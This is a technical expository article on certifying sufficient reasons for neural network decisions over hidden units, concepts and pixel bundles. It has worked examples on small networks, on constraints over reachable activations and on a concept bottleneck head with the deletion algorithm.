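# Sufficient reasons over hidden features and concepts: certifying which internal parts of a neural network settle a decision

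## What a sufficient reason is, and why one would want it inside the network

A sufficient reason for a classifier's decision is a set of parts of the input whose current values guarantee that decision, whatever values the other parts take. Suppose a bank's model refuses someone a loan, and would refuse anyone with the same income and debts, regardless of age or postcode. The applicant's income and debts are then together a sufficient reason for the refusal.

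Most methods for explaining a model rank the parts of an input by their estimated influence, without any guarantee about the result. A sufficient reason is a set of parts whose values fix the model's decision whatever values the other parts take. A single counterexample would refute a claim that a set is sufficient, so establishing the claim requires a proof. Since 2018 researchers have developed ways to obtain such proofs, mostly for the columns of a table or the pixels of an image. More recently, in a smaller body of work, researchers have sought the same guarantee for what a neural network computes between input and decision.

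### Classifiers, encoders and heads

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one class from a fixed list. A neural network computes this function in layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron holds a number called its activation. A layer computes its activations from those of the previous layer, usually by taking weighted sums and then applying a simple non-linear function. The most common such function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer has one neuron per class, and the network returns the class whose neuron has the highest value.

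*Towards Formal XAI* (Bassan and Katz, 2022) uses a network small enough to follow by hand, with three inputs and two classes. The input (1, 1, 1) produces the weighted sums 6, 9 and 11, which ReLU leaves unchanged because they are positive. The output layer turns these into 15 and −4, so the network predicts the first class. The values (6, 9, 11) are the network's internal representation of the input at that layer.

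One can cut any layered network at such a point and treat it as two functions in sequence. The encoder turns the input $x$ into a representation $z$, and the head turns $z$ into a class:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{head}(\mathrm{enc}(x)).$$

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) splits a vision model into an encoder, which maps pixels to a high-level representation $z$, and a head, which predicts the class from $z$. The head is itself a classifier, so any definition that applies to classifiers in general also applies to the head, with components of $z$ in place of pixels.

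### The two definitions

Call the parts in which an explanation is written its units, and number them 1 to $n$. Let $f(x) = c$. A set $S$ of units is a sufficient reason for this decision if

$$\forall x' \in D:\quad \Big(\bigwedge_{i \in S} x'_i = x_i\Big) \Rightarrow f(x') = c.$$

In other words, every setting $x'$ in $D$ that agrees with $x$ on $S$ gets the same class as $x$. The units outside $S$ are the free units, and $D$ is the allowed variation, the set of settings considered when judging sufficiency. In the earliest work $D$ contains every combination of values, while later work on images often allows only small changes to each pixel.

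The set of all units is always a sufficient reason, but a useless one, so we look for small sets. A sufficient reason is subset-minimal if no proper subset of it is sufficient, and cardinality-minimal if no other sufficient reason has fewer members. Definitions differ on whether a sufficient reason must be minimal. *Why this and not that?* (2025) requires minimality and notes that Barceló and colleagues do not. Other papers use the terms "abductive explanation" or "PI-explanation" (for prime implicant, the corresponding notion in logic). From here on, a sufficient reason need not be minimal.

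The companion notion deals with what would have to differ for the decision to differ. A set $C$ of units can change the decision if

$$\exists x' \in D:\quad \Big(\bigwedge_{i \notin C} x'_i = x_i\Big) \wedge f(x') \neq c,$$

and a contrastive explanation is a subset-minimal set of this kind. One successful change is enough; plenty of other changes to the same units may leave the decision where it was.

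### A classifier with three inputs

Take a rule for granting a licence. A candidate gets one by passing both a written test (unit 1) and a practical test (unit 2), or by holding an exemption (unit 3):

$$f(x) = (x_1 \wedge x_2) \vee x_3.$$

A candidate who has all three, the input (1, 1, 1), gets the licence. Three units give only eight sets to examine, and any combination of zeros and ones is allowed.

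| Units in the set | Held fixed, do they guarantee "yes"? | Changed alone, can they produce "no"? |
|---|---|---|
| none | no: (0, 0, 0) fails | no |
| 1 | no: (1, 0, 0) fails | no |
| 2 | no: (0, 1, 0) fails | no |
| 3 | yes, subset-minimal | no |
| 1, 2 | yes, subset-minimal | no |
| 1, 3 | yes, but 3 is enough | yes, by (0, 1, 0); subset-minimal |
| 2, 3 | yes, but 3 is enough | yes, by (1, 0, 0); subset-minimal |
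| 1, 2, 3 | yes, trivially | yes, but two units are enough |

The subset-minimal sufficient reasons are {3} and {1, 2}, and {3} is also cardinality-minimal. The contrastive explanations are {1, 3} and {2, 3}, because this candidate would be refused only if they lost the exemption and failed at least one test. The small network of Bassan and Katz has the same minimal sets at (1, 1, 1) when its inputs can only be 0 or 1.

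The two lists determine each other, because each consists of the minimal hitting sets of the other. A hitting set for a family of sets shares at least one member with each of them. Hitting both {3} and {1, 2} requires 3 and either 1 or 2, so the minimal hitting sets are {1, 3} and {2, 3}. Hitting both of those requires either 3 alone or 1 and 2 together, which gives {3} and {1, 2} again.

The same relation holds beyond this example. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved it for any classifier that can be written in first-order logic, which includes ordinary neural networks. They derived it from Reiter's 1980s result on diagnosing faulty systems, but there is also a short direct argument. Suppose $S$ is sufficient and $C$ can change the decision. They must share a unit, because otherwise $C$ would lie entirely among the free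 units, and changing it would break the guarantee. Conversely, suppose $S$ shares a unit with every set that can change the decision. The free units have nothing in common with $S$, so they cannot change the decision, and $S$ is sufficient. The sufficient reasons are therefore the hitting sets of the decision-changing sets, and the minimal sufficient reasons are the minimal hitting sets. The same argument with the roles exchanged shows that the minimal decision-changing sets are the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient reasons.

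The argument requires only that both definitions allow the same variation, so it applies to the head of a network and the components of $z$ just as it does to pixels or table columns.

Two consequences are useful in practice. First, as Bassan and Katz point out, if changing one unit alone can alter the decision, that unit belongs to every sufficient reason. For example, a candidate with input (0, 0, 1) has only the exemption to rely on, so every sufficient reason must include it. Second, *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states as a corollary that a unit occurs in some subset-minimal sufficient reason exactly when it occurs in some contrastive explanation. A unit missing from every set of one kind is therefore missing from every set of the other, so one can call it irrelevant to this decision without specifying the kind.

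### Where the idea came from

Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, introduced these explanations for classifiers that compute the probability of a class from a probabilistic model and output "yes" above some threshold. If its features are discrete, such a classifier is a yes/no function of those features. One can compile that function into a decision diagram, a branching graph that gives the same outputs, and read the explanations off the diagram.

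Shih and colleagues' running example is university admission based on four features: work experience, a first-time application, a passed entrance exam and good grades. The model gives an applicant with all four a 0.9971 probability of admission, against a threshold of 0.5. The acceptance has three subset-minimal sufficient reasons: work experience and grades; work experience, a first application and the exam; and a first application, the exam and grades. The duality that Ignatiev and colleagues proved two years later turns these into five contrastive explanations, which are all the pairs of features except first application and exam. The listed probabilities agree with this. Without work experience and grades, the probability of admission falls to 0.006, whereas an applicant who lacks only the first application and the exam still has a probability of 0.9057 and is admitted.

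They also tried a classifier that infers a US House member's party from 16 votes. For one Republican, it had 30 subset-minimal sufficient reasons, the shortest containing nine votes. So a single decision based on a few features can have many equally valid explanations. Compilation is also limited because the diagram can grow exponentially with the number of features.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, applied the idea to neural networks without the compilation step. They wrote the network as a list of linear constraints, with an on/off variable for each ReLU neuron. They then fixed the candidate units at their current values and used a general-purpose solver to search for values of the remaining units that would change the predicted class. If the solver proves that none exist, the candidate set is a sufficient reason.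 A solver used this way is a verifier, a program that either proves a property over a whole region of inputs or finds a counterexample.

In a paper published in the AAAI proceedings in July 2019, Ignatiev and colleagues tested two solvers on tables with 9 to 32 features and networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. The better solver found a subset-minimal explanation in under a second on average. The explanations kept about 60% of the features, averaged over the datasets. Most later work still builds on their method of querying a solver about one candidate set after another.

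### Why leave the pixels

The same paper gives early evidence that sufficient reasons can explain image classifications poorly. Ignatiev and colleagues trained networks with a hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons to tell apart two handwritten digits, such as 1 and 3, in 784-pixel images from the MNIST collection. The subset-minimal sufficient reasons kept 64% of the pixels on average. The program tried to drop pixels one at a time from the top left corner to the bottom right, so the pixels it kept were mostly at the bottom. They conceded that this result was logically correct but might not satisfy users, because it gives no reasonable hint as to why the image counts as a 3. Trying the pixels in another order produced a different set that was also proven sufficient.

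In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that the pixel is the wrong level of abstraction for the person reading the explanation. No theorem can settle this judgement about readers, but the digit pictures make it plausible. Bassan and Katz had already partly addressed the problem by grouping related pixels into "bundles" and proving sufficiency over those. Bundles make the explanation shorter and easier to take in, but on an image they still only mark a place, and the reader has to guess what about that place mattered.

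Pixel-level explanations are also slow to compute. In the digit experiment, one explanation took about 53 seconds even though the network was tiny, and no cardinality-minimal explanation was found within an hour. The usual procedure sends the verifier one query per pixel, and each query is an NP-complete problem. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) measured the effects of input size and depth separately. It timed VeriX, a well-known program for pixel-level explanations, on MNIST images resized from 10×10 to 50×50, and attributed the growth in runtime to the one-query-per-feature procedure. Adding layers to the network raised the runtime only moderately.

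Slow verification also makes the explanations harder to read. When a verifier reaches its time limit on a pixel, the procedure has to keep that pixel in the explanation, whether or not it matters. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, give an example from a network with roughly 230,000 ReLU neurons, where the explanation for one MNIST digit covers so much of the image that it is almost uninformative. They therefore list the pixels for which the verifier found a counterexample separately from those it could not decide.

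Computation is less of an obstacle than it was in 2018. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses fast approximate bounds to free many pixels at once, and reports explanations for a ResNet, a standard deep image network, on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. *Beyond $L_2$* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) still lists computationally demanding solver calls among the drawbacks of pixel-level methods. Faster solvers would not make pixel-level explanations easier to read, so readability is the stronger argument for looking for sufficient reasons inside the network.

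The same guarantee can be written over the internal values $z$. A set $S$ of internal units is sufficient if every allowed $z'$ that agrees with $z$ on $S$ satisfies $\mathrm{head}(z') = c$. There may be far fewer internal units than pixels, and the head is a smaller function to reason about than the whole network. But the guarantee covers only the head, so it doesn't explain why the encoder produced those values. It is also informative only to the extent that the units mean something, and a proof about the head can't give them meaning.

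Researchers have tried four kinds of internal unit. The simplest is a single neuron, or just whether it is active, which is easy to define exactly but has no label. A concept is something a person can name, such as "harbour" in a picture of a ship. Canizales and colleagues represent it as a direction in the space of representations. A prototype is a stored, encoded piece of a training image, and the network decides by scoring how closely parts of the new image resemble each prototype. Circuit components are the parts of a subgraph of the network that researchers believe produces some behaviour. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses verifiers to prove that such a subgraph agrees with the full model over a continuous region of inputs.

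## Stating the claim: which units are held fixed and what the others may do

The definition of a sufficient reason includes a set $D$ of allowed settings, and for hidden units the choice of $D$ can change whether a given set of units is sufficient. This choice gets little attention when the features are table columns, and most work on formal explanations implicitly treats every input as possible, according to *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*. Hidden units need more care because the encoder computes them all from the same input, so their values depend on one another and many combinations never occur. The claim "these hidden features suffice" has no definite meaning until one specifies which combinations are allowed.

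### A network with two hidden units

Let the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ be bits. The encoder computes $h_1 = x_1 \text{ AND } x_2$ and $h_2 = x_1 \text{ OR } x_2$, and the head outputs 1 when $h_1 + h_2$ is at least 2.

| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Hidden state $(h_1, h_2)$ | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |

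Take the input (1, 1). Changing either bit turns the output to 0, so the only sufficient reason over the inputs contains both.

Holding $h_1$ at 1 is not sufficient if $h_2$ may take either value, because the state (1, 0) has sum 1 and gives output 0. Holding $h_2$ alone also fails, because of (0, 1). The smallest sufficient reason over all four combinations is therefore $\{h_1, h_2\}$. But no input produces (1, 0), since two bits can't both be 1 without at least one of them being 1. Among the three states that inputs do produce, $h_1 = 1$ occurs only in (1, 1), so $\{h_1\}$ is sufficient over those. Both answers are correct for the same network and decision because they cover different sets of states.

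### What the free units may do

Write $z$ for the present hidden state and $S$ for the set of units held fixed. The most demanding choice is a box, which gives each unit a lower and an upper limit and allows every combination in between:

$$D = [l_1, u_1] \times \dots \times [l_n, u_n].$$

To work with a box, a verifier needs only the head and the limits. A ReLU unit has no upper limit of its own, so one has to be set. Limits derived from the permitted range of the inputs hold for every permitted input. Limits taken from recorded activations are tighter, but an unseen input may exceed them, and then the proof doesn't cover that input.

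The second answer in the example used reachable activations, $D = \{\mathrm{enc}(x') : x' \in X\}$, where $X$ is the set of permitted inputs. Soria and colleagues use reachable activations to define their explanations for prototype networks. Their condition concerns the hidden representation but quantifies over inputs. Since $X$ usually contains every image that the pixel range permits, including pure noise, the reachable activations still include far more than those that occur in use.

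Other definitions require the claim to hold in fewer states. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) sorts the methods for inputs into three groups, and their definitions transfer directly to hidden units. A robust sufficient reason has to hold within a small ball around the present state, $\|z' - z\|_p \le \epsilon$. The radius has no natural scale in a hidden layer, because one unit's value may range over hundreds while another's hardly changes. A baseline sufficient reason has to hold only in the state where every free unit takes a fixed reference value. For text, the paper suggests the mask token, which already stands for a missing word during a language model's training. Hidden units have no such convention, and zero is an arbitrary choice for a unit whose value is normally near 5.

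A probabilistic sufficient reason has to hold for most draws from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\Pr_{z' \sim \mathcal{D}}\big(\mathrm{head}(z') = c \mid z'_S = z_S\big) \ge \delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is the required probability. The condition $z'_S = z_S$ restricts the draws to states in which the fixed units actually have their present values. Some procedures instead draw the free units without accounting for how they depend on the fixed ones, which can give a different probability.

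Finally, one can let each free unit either keep its present value or be erased, usually by being set to zero. This on/off erasure allows $2^k$ states for $k$ free units. Canizales and colleagues judge concepts by erasing them from the representation.

The answers for $\{h_1\}$ at the input (1, 1) are as follows.

| Allowed variation | What $h_2$ may do | Is $\{h_1\}$ sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Box, bits only | be 0 or 1 | no: (1, 0) gives 0 |
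| Reachable activations | whatever some input with $h_1 = 1$ produces | yes |
| Small ball, real values | fall or rise by up to $\epsilon$ | no: $1 + (1 - \epsilon)$ is below 2 |
| Baseline (0, 0) | be 0 | no |
| Baseline (0, 1), the state of input (0, 1) | be 1 | yes |
| Distribution, whole inputs drawn uniformly | follow from the input drawn | yes, with probability 1 |
| Distribution, $h_2$ drawn separately | be 1 in three draws out of four | only if $\delta \le 3/4$ |
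| On/off erasure | stay at 1 or go to 0 | no: (1, 0) gives 0 |

The sufficiency claim fails here for a ball of any positive radius, because the state lies exactly on the head's threshold. If the units could only be 0 or 1, a ball of radius one half would contain only the present state, so even the empty set would be sufficient.

The definitions also differ in computational complexity. Bassan and colleagues proved that finding a cardinality-minimal sufficient reason for a ReLU network is NP-complete with a fixed baseline, $\Sigma_2^P$-complete for the robust kind, and NP$^{\mathrm{PP}}$-hard for the probabilistic kind. Complexity theorists believe the last two classes are harder than NP. The difficulty depends on how a candidate set is checked. A fixed baseline requires only a single run of the network. The robust kind requires a search through all the values in a ball, and the probabilistic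 kind requires a weighted count of the values in a distribution.

The choices also differ in whether a sufficient set stays sufficient when units are added, which matters for any method that removes units one at a time. With a box, the reachable activations, a ball or erasure, it always does, because fewer settings agree with the larger set. With probabilistic sufficiency, it may not. Take the input (0, 1) in the example, whose output is 0, and draw inputs uniformly. With nothing held fixed, the output is 0 with probability 3/4. Holding $h_2$ at 1 rules out the input (0, 0) and lowers the probability to 2/3. If $\delta = 0.7$, the empty set is sufficient and $\{h_2\}$ isn't. With a baseline, a sufficient set can also stop being sufficient, since adding a unit changes the single state being tested.

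Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) show in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that a greedy search that removes units one at a time until no single removal is possible may stop at a set that is not subset-minimal, because removing several units together could still work. They also prove that this problem disappears when the classifier is explained as a whole, by averaging the probability over all inputs. In the example, the average for the empty set is 0.625, and holding $h_2$ fixed raises it to 0.667. An explanation averaged over all inputs doesn't help someone who wants the reason for one particular decision.

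### From a larger set of states to a smaller one

If $S$ is sufficient over $D$ and $D' \subseteq D$, then $S$ is also sufficient over $D'$. This is because any state in $D'$ that agrees with $z$ on $S$ is also in $D$, so it gets class $c$.

The exact set of reachable activations is hard to describe because it depends on the whole encoder, but a box that contains it is easy to compute. A certificate that holds over the box therefore covers every permitted input. It also covers any ball, baseline or erased state inside the box.

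A sufficient reason that is subset-minimal over $D$ may not be subset-minimal over the smaller set $D'$. In the example, $\{h_1, h_2\}$ is subset-minimal over all four combinations, but $h_2$ is redundant over the reachable ones. A sufficient reason over $D$ is still sufficient over $D'$, so we can remove units from it until it is subset-minimal there. Every subset-minimal sufficient reason over $D$ therefore contains one over $D'$.

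Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, proved this relation for yes/no classifiers whose features follow known rules. One of their examples has the same three permitted states as the AND/OR network. The classifier outputs "yes" when two bits are equal, and the rule is that the first bit implies the second. At (1, 1), the reason shrinks from both bits to the first alone. The reduction can be arbitrarily large, because if one feature implies all the others, a reason with $n$ features can shrink to one.

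They also show how to reuse software that doesn't support constraints. One builds a function that returns "yes" on every forbidden state and matches the classifier on all others. This function's sufficient reasons for a "yes" are exactly those of the constrained classifier. Returning "no" on forbidden states instead produces the longest reasons, since each forbidden state then acts as a counterexample.

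Contrastive explanations change in the other direction. A set of units that can alter the decision within $D'$ can also alter it within $D$, so a contrastive explanation over $D'$ contains one over $D$ and may be longer. At (1, 1), $\{h_1\}$ and $\{h_2\}$ are both contrastive over all four combinations. Only $\{h_1\}$ is contrastive over the reachable ones, because changing $h_2$ alone would lead to (1, 0), which is unreachable.

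*Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) illustrates both effects with census data. Its classifier predicts a high income for a married man who works in sales and finished high school. If every combination of values is possible, the only subset-minimal sufficient reason consists of his education, marital status, occupation and family relationship ("husband"), and changing any one of the four can alter the prediction. But changing only his marital status would describe an unmarried husband. Adding the rule that husbands are married removes marital status from the sufficient reason and excludes that counterexample.

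Yu and colleagues extract such rules automatically from the training data, keeping only rules with no exceptions there. The guarantee therefore depends on trusting the data, so their method lists the rules each explanation used, and a reader can reject an explanation whose rules look wrong. One could extract rules about hidden units from recorded activations in the same way, but the resulting claim would be tested, not proved, unless someone also proved that the encoder obeys the rules on every input. That proof is trivial for the AND/OR network, but for a deep encoder it is a separate verification problem.

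### Combinations the network never meets

Most methods test whether a set is sufficient by keeping its values from the current input and replacing the rest. The result may be unlike anything the network has processed. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) describes a classifier that tells images of 0 from images of 1. A set of pixels may guarantee the answer "0" for every real image of either digit that shares those pixel values. But filling the remaining pixels with parts of other digits, or of cats, may change the answer to "1", in which case the set is no longer sufficient.

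The remedy that Amir and colleagues study is a second classifier $\pi$, which outputs 1 for inputs of the relevant kind. The guarantee then has to hold only where $\pi$ does so:

$$\forall x' :\quad \pi(x_S; x'_{\bar S}) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; f(x_S; x'_{\bar S}) = f(x).$$

Here $(x_S; x'_{\bar S})$ takes the units in $S$ from $x$ and the others from $x'$. Counting only natural inputs, as recognised by $\pi$, gives shorter and more natural explanations, but recognising a natural image can be much harder than telling a 0 from a 1. Explaining the classifier together with $\pi$ is provably at least as hard as explaining $\pi$. For a decision tree, one can find a subset-minimal sufficient reason in polynomial time, but adding a sufficiently expressive $\pi$ makes the task NP-hard. The certificate is also only as good as $\pi$, which in practice approximates the natural inputs.

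Amir and colleagues describe this problem for inputs, but it also arises in hidden layers. If $h_1$ comes from a run on (1, 1) and $h_2$ from a run on (0, 0), the combined state is (1, 0), which no input produces. The head never received this state in training, so its output there may not be meaningful. Researchers face the same problem when they study a circuit by patching activations from one run into another.

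Restricting the claim to reachable activations avoids this but allows explanations based on correlation. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, give a classifier with two binary features that uses only the first and outputs 1 when it is 0. Under the constraint that the second feature is 1 whenever the first is, the instance (0, 0) has two subset-minimal sufficient reasons, "the first feature is 0" and "the second feature is 0". The second reason is logically correct even though the classifier does not use the second feature, because the constraint means the first feature must be 0 whenever the second is.

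Such cases should be common in a hidden layer, because all its units are functions of the same input. Suppose the AND/OR network had a third unit that copies $h_1$ and has weight zero in the head. This unit alone would be a sufficient reason for the output at (1, 1) over reachable activations, even though disconnecting it would not change the output. It would never be part of a minimal reason over the box.

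Correlated units can also greatly increase the number of explanations. In another of Cooper and Amgoud's examples, the classifier depends only on the last of $n$ bits, and a constraint makes that bit 1 exactly when at least $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor$ of the others are 1. For $n = 21$ and an instance of all ones, any ten of the first twenty bits form a minimal reason. That gives 184,756 minimal reasons in addition to the last bit alone.

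Cooper and Amgoud propose to choose between reasons by their coverage, the set of permitted instances that satisfy the reason's condition, and to discard any reason whose coverage lies strictly inside another's. In their two-feature example, "the first feature is 0" covers two of the three permitted instances and "the second feature is 0" covers only one, so they discard the second reason. But coverage can't distinguish $h_1$ from its unused copy, because the two conditions hold for exactly the same inputs. Only the box, which lets the copy vary independently, shows that the head doesn't use the copy.

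Reachable activations are therefore the right choice for predicting what the whole network will do, and a box is better for finding out which units the head uses. Computing both is worthwhile when feasible. In the AND/OR network, the two answers differ only in whether they include $h_2$, because the encoder determines its value once $h_1$ is 1.

### True claims that explain little

Naming the allowed variation makes a claim definite, but the claim can still be empty. Suppose a network has three input bits and a hidden unit

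$$h = x_1 + 2x_2 + 4x_3.$$

If $h = 5$, then the input must be $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$, $x_3 = 1$. Over reachable activations, holding $h$ at 5 therefore fixes the entire input, so $\{h\}$ is a sufficient reason for whatever the network decides, and would be for any other classifier's decision on the same input.

Almost any weights would have the same effect as 1, 2 and 4. There are finitely many digital images of a given size, and two different images give a neuron the same weighted sum only if its weights satisfy a particular equation for that pair. Weights drawn at random from a continuous range satisfy none of these equations, with probability 1. So in exact arithmetic, the value of almost any active neuron that reads the whole image identifies the image, and the neuron is "sufficient" on its own.

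A box avoids the problem, since the other hidden units may then vary while $h$ stays at 5. To keep the reachable activations, one can hold units within intervals instead of at exact values:

$$\forall x' \in X:\quad \Big(\bigwedge_{i \in S} l_i \le \mathrm{enc}_i(x') \le u_i\Big) \Rightarrow f(x') = c.$$

Soria and colleagues use conditions of this form, with lower and upper bounds on how strongly each prototype is present. A claim that a neuron is active also restricts its value to an interval, which contains every value above zero.

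Wider intervals make stronger claims because more inputs satisfy them. Suppose the three-bit network's class is $x_3$. Then any $h$ from 4 to 7 guarantees class 1. This interval covers four of the eight inputs, and the reader learns from it that the decision depends on whether $h$ is large. If the class is $x_1$ instead, 4 and 6 both give class 0, so the only interval around 5 that guarantees class 1 contains no other value of $h$ and covers one input in eight. Intervals remove the emptiness only if they are wide enough, so an explanation should report their widths or, better, how many inputs they cover.

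Intervals do not solve the problem of units that lie too close to the output. Suppose the AND/OR network has one more unit, equal to 1 when $h_1 + h_2$ is at least 2, and the output copies it. This unit is sufficient under every allowed variation in the table, and no other set of units at that layer could be smaller or more certain, but it only restates the decision. In a network with two classes, the difference between the two final scores does the same, with "greater than zero" as its interval.

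No theorem determines the layer at which a guarantee starts to explain the decision rather than restate it, but we can at least check how much of the network's computation the guarantee covers. In the prototype networks that Soria and colleagues study, the head computes one weighted sum per class from each prototype's highest similarity score, so a proof about the head covers little of the network's computation.

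The encoder computes the hidden features from the input. Suppose the head of a ship classifier provably returns "ship" whenever a harbour feature is high. The encoder might compute that feature from cranes and quays, or from a photographer's watermark that appears on many harbour pictures. The proof over the box would be the same for either encoder.

A second guarantee can close the gap. Let $S$ with its intervals be sufficient for the decision over reachable activations, and let $P$ be a set of pixels that, when held fixed, keeps every unit in $S$ within its interval whatever values the other pixels take. Then $P$ is a sufficient reason for the decision, because any input that agrees with the original on $P$ has hidden values in the intervals, and those values determine the class. In the AND/OR network, keeping $h_1$ at 1 requires both input bits, so the one-unit reason in the hidden layer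 corresponds to two inputs. In a real image, a single hidden unit might depend on thousands of pixels, and finding $P$ brings back the heavy verification computation that hidden units were attractive for avoiding.

### Bundles of pixels

Bassan and Katz use bundles, a unit between pixels and hidden features. They divide the image into disjoint regions and either fix or free each region as a whole. Because a bundle consists of pixels, there is no encoder to account for. The pixels in a sufficient set of bundles together form a sufficient reason over the pixels, so the guarantee carries over to pixels without loss.

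They compared the two choices on the 100 handwritten digits that their network, with hidden layers of 30 and 10 neurons, classified with the least confidence. The time limit was one hour per image. With bundles, the program finished every image, in 115.3 seconds on average. With single pixels, it finished only 16% of them and averaged 3,264.5 seconds. On pictures of clothing, it finished every image either way, and bundles reduced the time only slightly, from 140.8 seconds to 119.6.

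Bundling pixels into regions gives a larger set of pixels, since keeping a region for the sake of one pixel keeps all of it. Bassan and Katz computed lower bounds on the size of the smallest pixel-level explanation, which limit how far from optimal a result can be. For the digits, explanations built from bundles had on average at most 5.13 times as many pixels as the smallest explanation, compared with 1.61 times for those built from individual pixels. Measured in bundles, the explanations were on average at most 1.49 times the smallest size. The relevant figure depends on whether the reader sees a few regions or several hundred dots. An image-segmentation algorithm drew the regions without using the network, so they are not guaranteed to match the distinctions the network makes.

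A claim about bundles must also specify what the free units may do. Bassan and Katz let every pixel in a free region vary independently, and they leave for later work an alternative in which the pixels of a region change only in a coordinated way. This would allow less variation, so every set they certified would remain sufficient, and some could be made smaller. It would also make a bundle more like a hidden feature, whose single value summarises many pixels.

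## Checking a candidate set and shrinking it, worked on a concept bottleneck

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network with named internal units. Its encoder outputs one score for each concept on a list that people have chosen, such as "bone spur" for a knee x-ray, and its head picks a class from those scores alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older design for modern deep networks. These models make a good first case because the head is often simple enough that one can check by hand whether a set of concepts is sufficient.

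Koh and colleagues turned an ordinary network into a concept bottleneck model by resizing one layer to have one neuron per concept and penalising wrong concept predictions during training. Their bird model has 112 yes/no concepts, such as wing colours and beak shapes, and a linear head that chooses among 200 species. Their x-ray model has 10 clinical concepts and a three-layer head. On the x-rays, the best bottleneck models had a slightly lower error than a standard network (0.418 against 0.441). On the birds, the standard network misclassified 17.5% of test photographs, while the bottleneck models misclassified between 19.9% and 24.3%.

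The attribute labels for the birds were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird the attributes that most photographs of its species show. The training labels therefore contain at most 200 combinations of attributes, while a box over 112 yes/no concepts contains $2^{112}$. Almost all the combinations in the box match no known species.

### The worst case for a linear head

Suppose a small model has four concepts with scores between 0 and 1. Its head computes

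$$\text{score} = 4\cdot\text{wing} + 3\cdot\text{beak} + 2\cdot\text{feathers} - 3\cdot\text{fur} - 2$$

and answers "bird" if the score is above 0. For one photograph, wing, beak and feathers each get 1 and fur gets 0, so the score is 7.

To check a set of concepts over the box, we set every free concept to the value that lowers the score most, which is 0 if its weight is positive and 1 if its weight is negative. The head only adds up its terms, so each free concept can take its worst value regardless of the others' values, and the resulting score is the minimum over the box. If this minimum is above 0, the set is sufficient; otherwise, the setting that produced it is a counterexample.

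| Concepts held fixed | Worst values of the others | Lowest score | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| wing, beak | no feathers, fur | 2 | yes |
| wing, feathers | no beak, fur | 1 | yes |
| wing, no fur | no beak, no feathers | 2 | yes |
| beak, no fur | no wing, no feathers | 1 | yes |
| beak, feathers | no wing, fur | 0 | no |
| feathers, no fur | no wing, no beak | 0 | no |

No single concept is sufficient, since even with wing alone fixed, the score can still fall to −1. The four sufficient pairs are therefore subset-minimal, and every set of three concepts contains one of them.

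It is quicker to work with what each concept can cost. Freeing wing can lower the score by 4, beak by 3, feathers by 2 and fur by 3. In general, for a concept with weight $w_i$ and present score $c_i$, the cost is

$$r_i = w_i c_i - \min(0, w_i),$$

and a set $S$ is sufficient exactly when the costs of the free concepts add up to less than the present score. The contrastive explanations come from the same numbers, as the minimal sets whose costs reach 7. They are {wing, beak}, {wing, fur} and {beak, feathers, fur}, which are also the minimal hitting sets of the four sufficient pairs, as duality requires.

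We now add the rule that an animal with feathers has no fur. The pair {beak, feathers} failed only because of a state with both feathers and fur. Under the rule, fixing feathers at 1 forces fur to 0, so the lowest score rises to 3 and the pair suffices. It becomes the fifth subset-minimal reason. The contrastive set {wing, fur} grows to {wing, feathers, fur}, because changing fur to 1 now requires changing feathers to 0.

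With two classes and no such rule, the smallest reason is also easy to find. We free concepts in order of how much each could lower the score, smallest first, and stop before the total possible drop reaches the score. No other choice frees more concepts, because the drops for any $k$ concepts add up to at least as much as the $k$ smallest drops. With 200 species, however, freeing a concept can lower the score against each rival species by a different amount. Checking a set still takes only one sum per rival, but choosing the largest set to free becomes a knapsack problem with one capacity per rival. Boumazouza and colleagues point out that this problem is NP-hard.

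The check needs limits on the scores. In some of Koh and colleagues' bird models, the head receives the raw number from which the encoder computes a concept's probability, and this number has no upper or lower limit. A free concept then has no worst value until someone chooses a range for it.

### Removing units one at a time

For heads where sorting by cost doesn't work, the standard method is the deletion algorithm. It needs only a way to check whether a given set is sufficient.

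1. Start with $S$ equal to the set of all units.
2. Take the next unit $i$ in some fixed order, and check whether $S$ without $i$ is still sufficient.
3. If it is, remove $i$ from $S$. If not, keep $i$ for good.
4. Return $S$ after trying every unit once.

In the example, suppose the algorithm tries to free the concepts in the order wing, beak, feathers, fur. Freeing wing lowers the score by 4, to 3, so the algorithm drops wing. Freeing beak as well would lower the score to 0, so beak stays. Freeing feathers instead leaves a score of 1, so the algorithm drops feathers, and fur has to stay. The result is {beak, no fur}. The reverse order gives {wing, beak}. Every order in this example ends with two concepts, but in general the order can affect the size of the result. For the candidate who passed both tests and holds an exemption, the algorithm returns the two tests if it tries to free the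 exemption first, and the exemption alone if it tries that last.

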